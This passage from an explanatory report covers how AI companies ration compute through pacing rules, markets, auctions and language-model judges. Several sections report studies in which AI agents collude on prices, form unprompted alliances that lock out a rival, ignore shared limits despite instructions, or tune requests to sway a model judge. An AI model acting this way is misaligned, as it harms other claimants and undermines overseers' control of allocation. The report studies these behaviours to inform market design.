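The price never falls below zero, and k is a small positive number. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan's network links adjust their prices in much the same way, but a link can't save unused capacity for later, while this rule spreads a budget over time.

Suppose a company has bought 1,000 GPU-hours that it can use any time in the next ten days, so its target is 100 a day. For simplicity, assume it updates the price once a day, with k = 0.01.

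| Day | Price | Hours used | Price the next day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.0 | 160 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 70 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 100 | 4.3 |

The company would accept a request worth 4.5 an hour on the first day, refuse it on the second and accept it on the third. It would refuse on the second day because it was using its hours too fast to be sure of having enough for more valuable requests later, though the changing answers seem arbitrary to whoever made the request.

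The method is a form of *dual descent*. The *dual* of the allocation problem is to find the price that gives the lowest ceiling on total value, as in the earlier calculation for the AI company. After each request, dual descent moves the current price a small step towards this one, using only the information in that request.

Balseiro and colleagues compare the rule with the best allocation possible in hindsight. If requests come independently from the same unknown distribution, and the budget grows in proportion to their number T, the expected shortfall grows no faster than the square root of T. With 100 times as many requests, the total shortfall may be ten times as large, which is a tenth as much per request. No method can guarantee slower growth under such general conditions. The same rate holds when demand follows a regular cycle, such as a working week. It also holds for indivisible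 requests, because the duality gap doesn't keep growing as small requests accumulate.

The guarantee is much weaker if requests can arrive in any order. The rule then secures only a fixed fraction of the best possible value, and the fraction depends on how scarce the resource is. If the ten-day company's most valuable requests all arrive on the last day, after a model launch, the rule will have kept roughly one day's worth of hours for them. The hours never run out too early, but the rule doesn't reserve extra hours for an event that isn't in its records. Managers who know the launch date should set a larger target for that day.

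The same rule can pace a team's spending in a credit market, where the budget is in credits. Balseiro and colleagues apply it to bidders in repeated auctions. The price is then the minimum value a credit must buy to be worth spending. This would help with the foresight that the efficiency proof assumes. The rule still needs a value for each request as it arrives, and it will pace a budget just as smoothly when those values are wrong.

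### Sudden price changes and thin markets

In the ten-day example, a k of 0.1 would have raised the price from 4 to 10 after the first day, and the company would have refused nearly everything on the second. If k is too small, the price takes days to respond to a real change. In the theory, the best k is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests. But the theory doesn't include the harm done by volatile prices, such as the work lost when a price rise interrupts a training job. Quota Marketplace interrupts jobs somewhat more often than conventional pools do.

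Prices jump most in a *thin* market, which has little supply and few bidders. Suppose a location has 50 chips and teams bid a total of 200 credits for them, so the price is 4 credits per chip. If another team bids 200 credits and nobody's needs are fully met, the price doubles to 8. In a market with 1,000 chips and 4,000 credits of bids, the same team would raise the price only to 4.2.

Google considered a separate market for each location, but small locations had volatile prices and about 3% lower occupancy than large ones. It therefore runs one worldwide market for each type of chip. As a result, a team's chips turn out to be in the wrong place in 10% of cases. Sivan and colleagues accept this because engineers can't plan around volatile prices.

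Google also limits how fast a team can spend. A team may bid only what it could afford to keep paying for the next 120 minutes. Without this rule, teams' bids would jump every five minutes, when the system pays their income and charges them.

This rule makes it harder to flood the market with saved credits, but it also restricts teams with an emergency. A team with 1,000 credits and no further income can bid at most 500 an hour, even if it has only one urgent hour of work.

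Even with this rule, a team can artificially raise prices by bidding for a job that never runs, because Google charges only for jobs that run.

### Changing the price of AI answers

AI companies could also vary the prices they charge customers. Zhu simulated a provider with 512 chips and three models. The provider sells immediate answers at a fixed price and deferred answers, due within two hours, at a discounted *spot price*. It revises the discount every 15 minutes. It can also move chips between models, which takes 30 seconds to five minutes.

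In the simulated week, a model launch on Wednesday doubles demand for the largest model, and there is a power shortage on Friday. Over 20 runs, changing both the prices and the division of chips earned 7.4% more profit than always charging half price with a fixed division.

| What the provider can change | Extra profit over the week |
|---|---:|
| Spot prices only | 2.7% |
| Chips assigned to each model only | 5.2% |
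| Both | 7.4% |
| Both, with perfect forecasts | 8.0% |

On the five ordinary days, the full method gained 2.5%, nearly all of it from prices. On the day of the launch it gained 38.4%, but changing prices alone hardly helped. In the run that Zhu describes in detail, a provider with fixed prices and fixed chips failed to deliver 0.6 billion tokens of immediate answers during the surge, and so did one that changed only its prices. A higher spot price puts off customers who are willing to wait, but there were too few copies of the large model to serve the customers who needed an answer at once. Moving chips to that model cut the shortfall to 0.01 billion tokens.

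In Zhu's model, the provider should respond to brief surges in demand by adjusting prices and move chips only for lasting surges, because an extra copy of an AI model has to earn back the cost of loading and unloading it. In one test, with a cost of $120 per copy, the provider moved chips only for surges that lasted at least three hours.

Customers for deferred answers also did better overall. Zhu puts their total benefit, minus what they paid, at 6.5% more than under the fixed discount, although the average wait rose from 11 to 15 minutes. Some customers may still have been worse off, such as those who could afford only half price and needed the service during a busy hour.

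The 7.4% depends on a fleet, prices and two emergencies that Zhu invented, though the daily pattern of demand comes from a real marketplace. About half the gain in profit, $13,300 of $25,600, comes from avoiding penalties for undelivered immediate answers, which in the model are five times the price of the answer. The modeled provider also has no competitors, and its customers don't wait for prices to fall before submitting work. The difference between ordinary days and emergencies seems more likely than the percentage to carry over to real providers.

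### Worse answers can create more demand

Many providers respond to a surge by giving customers a smaller model or less reasoning instead of raising prices. Sanabria (2026) shows in *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* how this can make a shortage worse. Each answer takes less time, which should free capacity, but people who get a bad answer ask again.

Let d be the probability that an answer fails the user, and r the probability that a user whose answer failed tries again. The average number of attempts per task is:

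attempts = 1 / (1 − d × r)

In Sanabria's example, a strong model takes 100 milliseconds per answer and never fails. A weaker one takes 60 milliseconds but fails 60% of the time, and users retry after 80% of those failures. So 48% of its answers lead to another request, and each task takes 1.92 attempts on average, or about 115 milliseconds. Per task, the weaker model uses 42% less electricity than the strong one but 15% more of the provider's capacity. A provider that measures only usage per answer will think the weaker model saves both electricity and capacity.

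This can be disastrous during a surge. Suppose the provider can give 30,000 strong answers a second, and 33,300 new requests arrive each second. The queue grows by 3,300 a second, so the provider switches everyone to the weaker model, which can give 50,000 answers a second. But 24,000 of those answers lead the user to send another request. The provider now completes only 26,000 tasks a second, and the queue grows by 7,300 a second. Occupancy would still look excellent, because every machine is busy throughout.

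The provider may also fail to switch back to the strong model. After the surge, demand falls to 20,000 requests a second. About 2,000 requests would be in progress at any moment with the strong model, but retries keep the number at about 2,300 with the weaker one. If the provider restores the strong model only when the number falls below 2,200, it will never switch back, even though it has plenty of capacity.

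The allocator can avoid this by choosing whom to give the weaker model. Suppose that for 30% of requests, such as simple formatting jobs, the weaker model fails only 5% of the time and 30% of the users who get a failed answer try again. If the provider moves just these requests to the weaker model before the surge, the whole load fits within its capacity. Sanabria's rule is a form of value per hour that accounts for retries. It divides the harm a worse answer would do to each customer by the capacity it would free, net of retries, and downgrades the customers with the lowest ratio first.

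Sanabria tested the idea in simulations of five providers, using public data on their models' speed, quality and prices. Of 72 combinations of model and customer type, 14 saved energy but used more capacity. For Kimi, a Chinese provider, no policy did better than always using the strongest model. A version of the rule that recalculated the shadow price of capacity every hour, without planning ahead, did as well as or slightly better than full planning for three providers. For the simulated Anthropic, where demand surged, the hourly rule cost 124 times as much as full planning. Part of that difference may come from rounding, since the hourly rule gives all customers of the same type the same model.

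These simulations assume both the retry rates and the large penalty for long queues, which makes up most of the total cost. They also assume that users retry immediately, although a real user may come back an hour later, when the surge is over. Providers could measure much of this from their own records by counting how often someone asks nearly the same question again within a few minutes.

Those records would miss people who don't notice that an answer is wrong. They don't ask again or cancel their subscriptions, so the worse model seems harmless to them in the provider's data, and Sanabria's ranking would make them the first to get it. The same would happen to people who notice the error but have no other provider and give up on the task. A provider that wants to protect both groups has to check the answers directly, because these failures won't lengthen the queue or raise the price of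 capacity.

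## Getting honest claims from people and AI agents

So far the AI company's managers have set the value of every team's hours. The teams know more about their own work, so most companies ask them, which gives each team a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the hours are free and go to whoever states the highest value. The exploratory research team gets nothing if it honestly says its hours are worth 3 each. If it says 11, it gets all 300 hours it wants, taking 200 from the training run and 100 from safety evaluations, and the true total value falls from 7,400 to 6,700.

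Charging everyone the clearing price removes this temptation but can create the opposite one, to ask for too little. At a price of 4, the training team pays 2,000 for 500 hours that are worth 3,000 to it, a gain of 1,000. If it asks for only 400 hours, the safety team can have all 200 it wants, and the price can fall to 3. The training team then gains 2,400 − 1,200 = 1,200. The company loses 200 because 100 hours have moved to less valuable work. Only a buyer as large as the training team can move the price like this.

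### Charging for the loss to others

Externality payments remove both temptations. To set a claimant's payment, the allocator compares what the others get in the best allocation with the claimant and in the best one without it. If the AI company has no floor for safety, the charges are:

| | Hours | Others' value without it | Others' value with it | Externality payment | Charge at a price of 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
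| Customer serving | 400 | 4,700 | 3,400 | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| Training run | 500 | 5,700 | 4,400 | 1,300 | 2,000 |
| Safety evaluations | 100 | 7,300 | 7,000 | 300 | 400 |
| Exploratory research | 0 | 7,400 | 7,400 | 0 | 0 |

Without customer serving, safety evaluations would have received 100 of its 400 hours at 4 each and research the other 300 at 3 each, so customer serving pays 400 + 900 = 1,300. Under the uniform price, it pays 4 for each of the 400 hours, although only 100 of them are worth that much to anyone else.

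Under these charges, a team's gain is:

gain = its own value + the others' value − the others' value without it

The team's claim can't affect the last term. The first two terms add up to the total value, which the allocator tries to maximize. So if the team tells the truth, the allocator searches for the outcome the team likes best, whatever the other teams claim.

A team that lies bears the whole loss it causes. If the research team claims a value of 11 an hour, it pays 1,600 for hours worth 900 to it, and its loss of 700 equals the company's loss. If the training team asks for only 400 hours, it gains 1,500 instead of 1,700. The method also works for a training run that needs all 500 hours or none, because it doesn't depend on a clearing price.

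### Budgets, collusion and repetition

The argument assumes that a team can pay its charge and could spend those credits on something else. If customer serving has only 1,000 credits, it can't pay 1,300, so it does better to pretend that it needs 300 hours, which would cost 900. If credits expire at the end of the day, research has no reason to avoid a false claim, because it couldn't have used the 1,600 credits for anything else.

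The guarantee also applies only to a team acting alone. Research gets no hours whether or not it makes a request. But if it withdraws, the charge for serving falls from 1,300 to 400, the charge for training also falls by 900, and safety pays nothing. These three teams save 2,100 in total and can reward research with a favour. The allocation stays the same in this case, but managers can no longer tell from the charges what the hours are worth to anyone else.

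When the same teams compete every week, one team can also inflate its claims to use up another's credits. If research claims 3.9 credits an hour instead of 3, it still gets nothing and pays nothing, but customer serving now pays 1,570 credits and may run out before a week when research really wants the chips. If managers use claims to set next quarter's budgets, teams will also adjust their claims to influence those budgets.

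People also have to understand the charges. Customer serving pays 3.25 an hour, safety 3.00 and training 2.60. Training pays the lowest rate because 100 of its hours would otherwise have sat idle. That is a good reason, but it won't be obvious to the other teams. To check her charge, a team leader would have to rerun the allocation without her team, using everyone else's claims. If she doesn't trust the calculation, she may pad her request anyway.

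### Bidding for a place in the queue

Harris and colleagues apply externality payments to requests waiting for a language model. Each user bids what it would be worth to move their request from the back of the queue to the front, and moving halfway counts for half as much. Suppose three unrelated requests have bids of 6, 4 and 2 cents. The first pushes each of the others back one place, which is half the distance from front to back, so its user pays 2 + 1 = 3 cents. The second user pays 1 cent and the third pays nothing.

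Bids change the order only within limits set by the cache, so requests that begin with the same text stay together. How much time this saves depends on the requests. In tests on one GPU with a queue of 1,024 requests, ordering by bid alone made the average wait 2.4 times as long for sessions recorded from coding agents, and up to 12 times as long for requests that branched from long shared articles. When all the saved results fitted in memory, order didn't affect speed, so keeping the groups together lost 20% of the value without saving time.

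When the researchers gave requests independent values, the auction produced 12% to 18.6% more value than an order that ignored bids, with almost the same waiting times. The gain reached 100% when only one group of related requests had any value. Overall, the auction achieved about 80% of the value that ordering by bid alone would have, and Harris and colleagues prove that it can never achieve less than half. The researchers made up the values and assumed honest bids, so the experiment measures how useful honest bids would be. The argument that users would bid honestly is theoretical, and the researchers leave protection against collusion for future work.

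A user with a fixed budget can't simply bid the full value every time, because the money might run out before the most important requests arrive. Harris and colleagues therefore supply an automatic bidder that scales down all of a user's bids by the same factor:

bid = value / (1 + μ)

The program adjusts μ with the pacing rule that Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni studied, which raises μ and so lowers the bids whenever payments exceed a target. A user with $10 to spend over 100 rounds has a target of 10 cents a round. At μ = 0.25, the program bids 8 cents for a request worth 10 cents.

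Automatic bids depend on users' budgets as well as on how much they value their requests. A user on a tight budget might bid 5 cents for a request worth 10 cents and lose to someone who bids 6 cents for a request worth 6. In simulations, automatic bidding reduced total value by about 10% on average.

### When the allocation is only nearly the best

Externality payments guarantee honesty only if the allocator finds the best allocation, which large systems often don't attempt. Suppose service 1 needs machine A, service 3 needs machine B, and service 2 needs both. Each machine can handle one request, and requests for the three services are worth 7, 10 and 7. An allocator that takes the most valuable request first serves service 2 and blocks the other two, for a total of 10 instead of 14. If the claimant for service 1 reports 11 instead of 7, the allocator serves services 1 and 3. That claimant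 pays 3, because the others get 7 instead of the 10 they would get without it, and so gains 4 by lying. This lie improves the allocation, but claimants have no reason to tell only lies that do.

Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, simulated such markets with AI agents as the buyers. For each of 20 combinations of capacity and number of agents, they looked for the most profitable lie a single agent could tell while the rest stayed honest. Without overlaps like the one between the two machines above, taking the most valuable request first gives the best allocation, and with externality payments no lie was profitable in any combination. With an overlap, lying was profitable in 13 of the 20, the same 13 in which the allocator sometimes missed the best allocation. A company therefore can't add externality payments to a fast approximate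 scheduler like CvxCluster and expect the guarantee against profitable lies to hold.

Lovén and colleagues ran the same test on a market that searches for clearing prices. Agents gained by lying in 12 of the 20 combinations when the services were arranged as a tree, in 9 when the arrangement had an overlap, and in none when all the services shared the same machines. When they gained, it was usually by overstating their values by 10% to 30%. The market adjusts its prices 15 times and then stops, whether or not demand matches supply. If demand still exceeds supply, the agents who report the largest gain at the final prices get priority, so an agent can move ahead by exaggerating its values.

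Tight capacity made lying much more profitable. On the tree, some agent could gain by lying in 4% of runs at full capacity and in 94% at a tenth of that capacity. The search measures the gain from the best possible lie, which a real agent might not find. Still, managers who rely on market prices to handle a severe shortage should expect claims to be least reliable then.

### Paying what you bid

A *first-price auction* is much simpler, since the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Nobody has to trust a hidden calculation, but bidders have a reason to bid less than their true value. Suppose one agent values a job at 10 but bids 6, hoping to pay less, while another values it at 7 and bids 6.5. The second agent wins, and 3 units of value are lost.

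Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, a study from Google DeepMind and Google Research, ask how much value such underbidding destroys when AI agents compete to answer users' prompts. An agent's value for a prompt is the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of producing it. Earlier theory guarantees that strategic bidding preserves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Trivedi and colleagues show that close competition raises this guarantee. If at least two bidders always value the prompt at a fraction α of the expected top value or more, the guarantee becomes:

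share of the best value ≥ (1 − 1/e) + α/e

With α = 0.5, it is about 82%. When the second bidder is usually but not always that strong, the guarantee is weaker, but additional strong competitors can make up for this.

In a simulation with 110 language models and more than 30,000 prompts, the auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible value. It still achieved 98.8% when the researchers searched for strategies that reduced the total value but were nearly the best for each bidder. Sending each type of prompt to the model that was best at that type achieved 89.4%.

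The results were worse when one model had no close rival. In a group with one strong general model and three weak specialized ones, the winner bid 29% below its value on average, and the auction lost 5.1% of the possible value. Replacing one of the weak models with a second strong one cut the loss to 0.8%. A platform can get a similar benefit by entering its own model, whose published value serves as a minimum bid.

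Honest bids therefore aren't always necessary for a good allocation, but managers who treat first-price bids as the bidders' true values will underestimate how much the winners would be willing to pay. In this simulation, each bidder also had a good estimate of its own value, based on how the model had done on similar prompts.

### Agents that misjudge themselves

A truthful mechanism can elicit only what a claimant believes, and an AI agent may be wrong about its own abilities. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) tested six models on 93 real software problems. Before attempting each problem, the models estimated their chance of solving it in one try and the number of tokens they would need.

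| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Tokens predicted | Tokens used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

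All six models underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of about 31. Only the two Claude models predicted their successes better than guessing the average success rate for every problem would have. Newer models may predict their own performance better, but an allocator should test that before relying on their claims.

Small errors of this kind can decide who gets the work. Fradkin and Krishnan converted each prediction into the lowest payment at which the agent would expect to break even, with a $2 penalty for failure:

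asking price = (cost + 2 × chance of failure) / chance of success

An agent with an 80.6% chance of succeeding at a job that costs 5 cents should ask for 54 cents. If it instead believes its chance is 92.9%, it asks for 21 cents, and if it believes its chance is 63.2%, it asks for $1.24. A set of simulated auctions gave the models no reason to lie and capped payment at a random amount up to $1. Gemini won 84.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although neither lied and both solved the same share of the problems.

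Showing the models their own track records corrected much of the average error in their stated chances of success, which rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, against an actual success rate of 79.0%. But the models' average profit in the auctions did not improve. Even with an accurate estimate of its overall success rate, a model still has to predict which problems it will fail.

An allocator could correct the claims itself, and Fradkin and Krishnan suggest scoring bids partly by how accurate an agent's past predictions were. This should help with an agent that is honestly mistaken, but a strategic claimant that knows the allocator will cut its claims by a fifth can raise them by a quarter to offset the cut.

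Fradkin and Krishnan also compared a market-style system with one in which a language model read each problem and chose who should solve it. With the language model choosing, the team solved 27 of 50 problems. With the market, it solved 29 in one run and 23 in another. The two market runs differ too much for the test to show which method is better.

### Agents that form alliances

Agents may also find ways to work together that nobody suggested. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three profit-seeking agents, A, B and C, compete for one GPU. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of GPU time cost $30 an hour and later hours cost $150. Each agent started with $180, exactly enough for the first stage at the lower price, and received $500 for completing that stage. After completing a stage,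 an agent could "guarantee" one other agent, which moved that agent to the front of the queue and the guarantor to the back.

Agent A always went first, and B was next in line. A then guaranteed C in four of six trials and never guaranteed B. C reciprocated in four trials and helped B in the other two. In one trial C explained, "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance."

When a guarantee was free, A and C tended to alternate until they had used all 20 cheap hours. Both finished their jobs, and B couldn't afford to start. With a fee of $80, the alliance between A and C usually ended after A's second stage, and Huang and colleagues counted fewer cases of monopolization.

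The fee looks less successful if we count finished jobs, since it produced only one, compared with two when the guarantee was free. When the alliance ended early, A and C had used 16 cheap hours, and the remaining four were too few for B's first stage. B still couldn't finish, and C, now behind B in the queue, didn't finish either. Without any guarantees, all three agents would have completed their first stages in 18 hours, and none could have afforded the second. At most two jobs could have been finished, so the alliance made good use of the GPU. The problem is that A and C chose who would lose out without considering whose job mattered most.

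Huang and colleagues found that warnings and instructions to behave fairly were often not enough to stop such strategies. Another of their experiments shows why. Five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power per round, and each could request between 2 and 8. If they requested more than 20 in total, each agent received:

amount received = request × (20 / total requested)²

If all five agents ask for 4, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 instead, it gets about 5.6 and the others get about 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets 2. Within a single round, an agent never gets more by asking for less than 8, whatever the others do.

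The researchers tried three sets of instructions. There was less waste when agents were told to put the shared limit first, or were given the limit and their own results without a stated order, than when they were told to put their own results first. But the agents kept exceeding the limit under all three. Changing the allocation rule would probably help more than changing the instructions. Under max-min fairness, an agent that asks for 8 while the others ask for 4 still gets 4, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

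Agents can also collude on prices without being told to. Huang and colleagues had three agents sell identical goods for ten rounds, where the lowest price won the sale. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the agents were told to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they were also given a patient, reward-seeking personality. There were few runs, but the results suggest that banning explicit agreements won't be enough to keep a market among agents competitive.

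### Two ways to game Google's market

Sivan and colleagues describe two weaknesses in Quota Marketplace. The first is that each business unit issues its own credits and can make its saved credits worth more by issuing fewer new ones. Suppose a unit with a weight of 1,000 issues 10,000 credits an hour, each worth 0.1, and saves 50,000 of them. If it then issues only 1,000 an hour, each credit is worth 1. The market value of its savings rises from 5,000 to 50,000, which gives the unit purchasing power that the company never granted it.

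Google could record the value of each credit when it was issued, but then two credits in the same account would buy different amounts, and nobody could tell at a glance what a balance was worth. Or it could shrink old balances whenever a unit issues fewer credits. Teams would then lose savings because of a decision by the head of their unit, and Sivan and colleagues expect many complaints. Limits on bids slow the spending of hoarded credits but don't correct their value.

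The second weakness is that a team can raise prices for free by bidding for a job that never runs. For example, it could request every chip of one type at one location for a job that is unlikely to start and is set to fail immediately if it does.

Charging for chips as soon as the market allocates them would stop this, but honest teams would pay for chips they couldn't use when the scheduler failed to find them in the right place or arrangement. These failures should become less common as Google connects the market more closely to the scheduler.

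Externality payments would also help. Removing any one ordinary job wouldn't free enough chips for the fake job to run, so the fake job wouldn't add to the others' charges. But each job would then have its own price, so engineers would lose the single price per chip they now use to plan their work.

For now, Google also relies on a policy that forbids employees from deliberately disrupting other teams. A company that lets AI agents write their own bids would have less reason to trust such a policy, because an agent could discover the trick while just trying to get more chips for its team.

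## Letting a language model judge the requests

Bids and forms reduce a request to a few numbers. Suppose the AI company's safety team writes that it needs 150 hours by Thursday, because Friday's release depends on the results, and that another 50 hours would repeat old tests and could wait. The managers' table would list this as 200 hours worth 4 each. A language model can read the whole request, identify the two separate requests in it, and send the team a question about what would happen if the results came on Saturday. It can do this for thousands of requests a day.

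But nothing in the request shows whether those 150 hours matter more than 150 hours of serving customers. If the managers haven't said either, the model will still answer, and its answer will imply an objective that nobody chose.

### The objective a model applies by default

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models as allocators of work. Each model played the mayor of a small town with 12 workers, who were smaller language models of varying ability. The mayor assigned mathematics problems and research questions one at a time. A worker earned a commission for every assignment, whether or not it solved the task, and if it failed, the mayor could choose someone else. After each assignment, the mayor saw every worker's record, the overall return and the Gini index, here on a scale from 0 to 1. There were 63 runs of 50 tasks, and the score for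 each was:

score = (1 − Gini index) × (tasks solved / compute used)

| Allocator | Fairness (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fairness-first rule | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Efficiency-first rule | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

The fairness-first rule gives each task to the worker who has had the fewest, and the efficiency-first rule picks from the workers with the best returns so far. Both beat all 20 models, and random choice beat 15 of them. Not every simple rule did well, since a compromise rule that chose among the six workers with the best returns scored only 17.01.

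Newer models have since replaced those in the test and may do much better. The score also imposes its own trade-off, because it multiplies return by fairness, so doubling the return makes up for halving the fairness. The models had instructions to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", but the instructions didn't mention this trade-off. Nineteen of the 20 models got a better return than the fairness-first rule, and all 20 were fairer than the efficiency-first rule. A manager who cared mostly about return would prefer almost any of the models to the rule with the top score.

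Even so, the models probably did badly by any reasonable exchange rate between fairness and return. If the two rules solve about the same share of tasks, using each rule for half the tasks would give a fairness of about 0.60 and a return of about 59, both better than DeepSeek's results. By the same rough estimate, some mix of the two rules does at least as well as each of the other models.

The models' priorities also shifted with small changes in their instructions. When Shi and colleagues promised rewards for equal distributions, fairness rose by 0.08 on average and the return fell by 7.28. Threatening penalties for inequality raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness by 0.23 and lowered its return by 17.92. Limiting explanations to one sentence usually made the distribution less equal, and DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to below 0.5. An operator who shortens a model's reasoning to save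 compute could therefore change who gets the work, even if the stated aim stays the same.

Some models also relied too much on reputation. Every worker came with a profile of test scores. The number of tasks Grok 4 gave each worker correlated at 0.88 with those scores and only 0.26 with the returns the workers delivered. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 0.56 and 0.76. A judge like Grok 4 might keep giving GPU-hours to a famous team long after its results had declined.

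### Rating, ranking and splitting

A company could have a model score requests one at a time, rank them side by side or divide the hours directly. The three methods can favour different people, even though they look equivalent.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote 75 appeals by hand and combined each with names that signal four racial groups and two genders. When the models rated single requests from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants with the same story, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When they ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.07 places behind White ones, and there was no clear difference for Black claimants. These gaps are tiny, but the direction of the apparent bias for or against Asian claimants depended on the format.

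The models also divided $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests differed only in the claimants' names, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the stories differed too, equal splits became rare, and the average gap between White claimants and other groups grew from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognized the first kind of request as a test of bias, though an equal split is also the right answer when only the names differ. Some of the growth may be noise, because the average ignores the direction of each model's gap, so chance differences don't cancel out.

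The claimants' explanations affected how much money they got far more than their names did. People whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more than people who had made a bad choice. Those people got $691 more than people with a stigmatized problem such as drinking. Within that last group, people who mentioned treatment got $795 more than those who didn't.

The models considered blame without being told to. Lukk points out that people judge welfare claimants in much the same way, but that doesn't make it right. In a company, one team might lose its results in a power cut while another forgets to save them. Both need the same hours to redo the same work, but a model might favour the first team. The managers might want that, since it rewards care, or they might want only to maximize the value of the hours. If they leave the choice to the model, they may never learn that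 it took blame into account.

### Judging one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 150 people on whether one's own share of something is fair. Judging one's own share differs from allocating things among others, so the study is only indirect evidence about how a model would behave as a judge. It is more direct evidence about AI agents that negotiate for a team.

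In one case, you and three other pirates find treasure worth $236 to you, and you get a trophy and a jacket worth $73. Your share is *proportional* because it is more than a quarter of the total. But if another pirate gets the diamond, the stone bust and the radio, which are worth $101 to you, your share fails the envy test because you value that pirate's share more than your own.

Models matched the answer of the person they were paired with between 55% and 67% of the time, and stronger reasoning didn't reliably help. Most were stricter than people. They usually accepted shares that passed the envy test, but accepted weaker guarantees less often. When items can't be divided, there may be no allocation that passes the test for everyone, so an agent this strict could reject a deal its own team would have taken.

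The wording of the question largely determined which standard the models used. People considered their share fair 73% of the time when asked whether it was acceptable, and 31% when asked whether they would keep it or swap. Phi-4, a small model, fell similarly from 63% to 26%, but DeepSeek-R1 rose from 25% to 46%. The written reasoning of three models helps explain these changes. When they knew only their own share and were asked whether it was acceptable, they mostly checked whether it was at least a quarter of the total. When they could swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the allocation already passed the envy test.

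Training a model on a company committee's past decisions might not solve this. Han and colleagues trained two models further on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on some questions by giving the most common answer, but it got no better at telling fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on the swap questions dropped by over 40%. The researchers blame the small amount of data, so a larger set might work. But most companies' records of compute decisions are probably small too, and learning the usual answer is least useful when the committee was split.

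Han and colleagues recommend having a model report, with each decision, the standard it used. A manager who wanted hours allocated by need could then notice that the model was checking for equal shares. But the model might not have used the standard it reported, so she would still have to compare that standard with the allocations.

### Choosing between research proposals

Research compute goes to projects before anyone knows how they will turn out, so someone has to judge the proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can do this for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model then had to pick the one that a researcher preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated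 77% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so even a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Skill at other work doesn't seem to carry over to this task. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

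An allocator could reduce some of the models' errors. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, which is a good reason to ask in both orders and average the answers. Models also favoured proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, but it didn't reliably help the other models.

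The 77% overstates the researchers' reliability, because the 92 pairs are the easy ones. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was confident after discussion and gave the two proposals scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A commenter on the LessWrong post *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would have succeeded.

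Models do much better once someone has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments and interpreted the results on eight AI research tasks, while a separate program wrote the code. The best human expert used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37 times. Each task had a score that showed whether an experiment helped, but there is no such score for choosing between two research programmes. A company therefore has better grounds for letting a model divide computing time among a project's experiments than among the company's projects.

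### Claimants who write for the judge

Once teams know that a model reads their requests, they will write for it. This could matter, since a sentence about treatment was worth $795 out of $10,000 in Lukk's results. The models in Baig and colleagues' test favoured proposals that answered the question closely, so a team might gain by repeating the wording of the call for proposals. Exaggerating an idea's originality may also work. Thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding from a biology exercise that Claude Mythos 5.2 is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overestimates how new minor variations are.

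If the judge is a model that anyone can rent, a team's AI agent could write 50 versions of a request, test them on a copy of the judge, and submit the one that scores highest. It could do this without lying in any of them. This favours teams with better AI, as bidding agents do. But bidding at least uses up some of a team's credits, whereas making a request more persuasive takes almost no resources.

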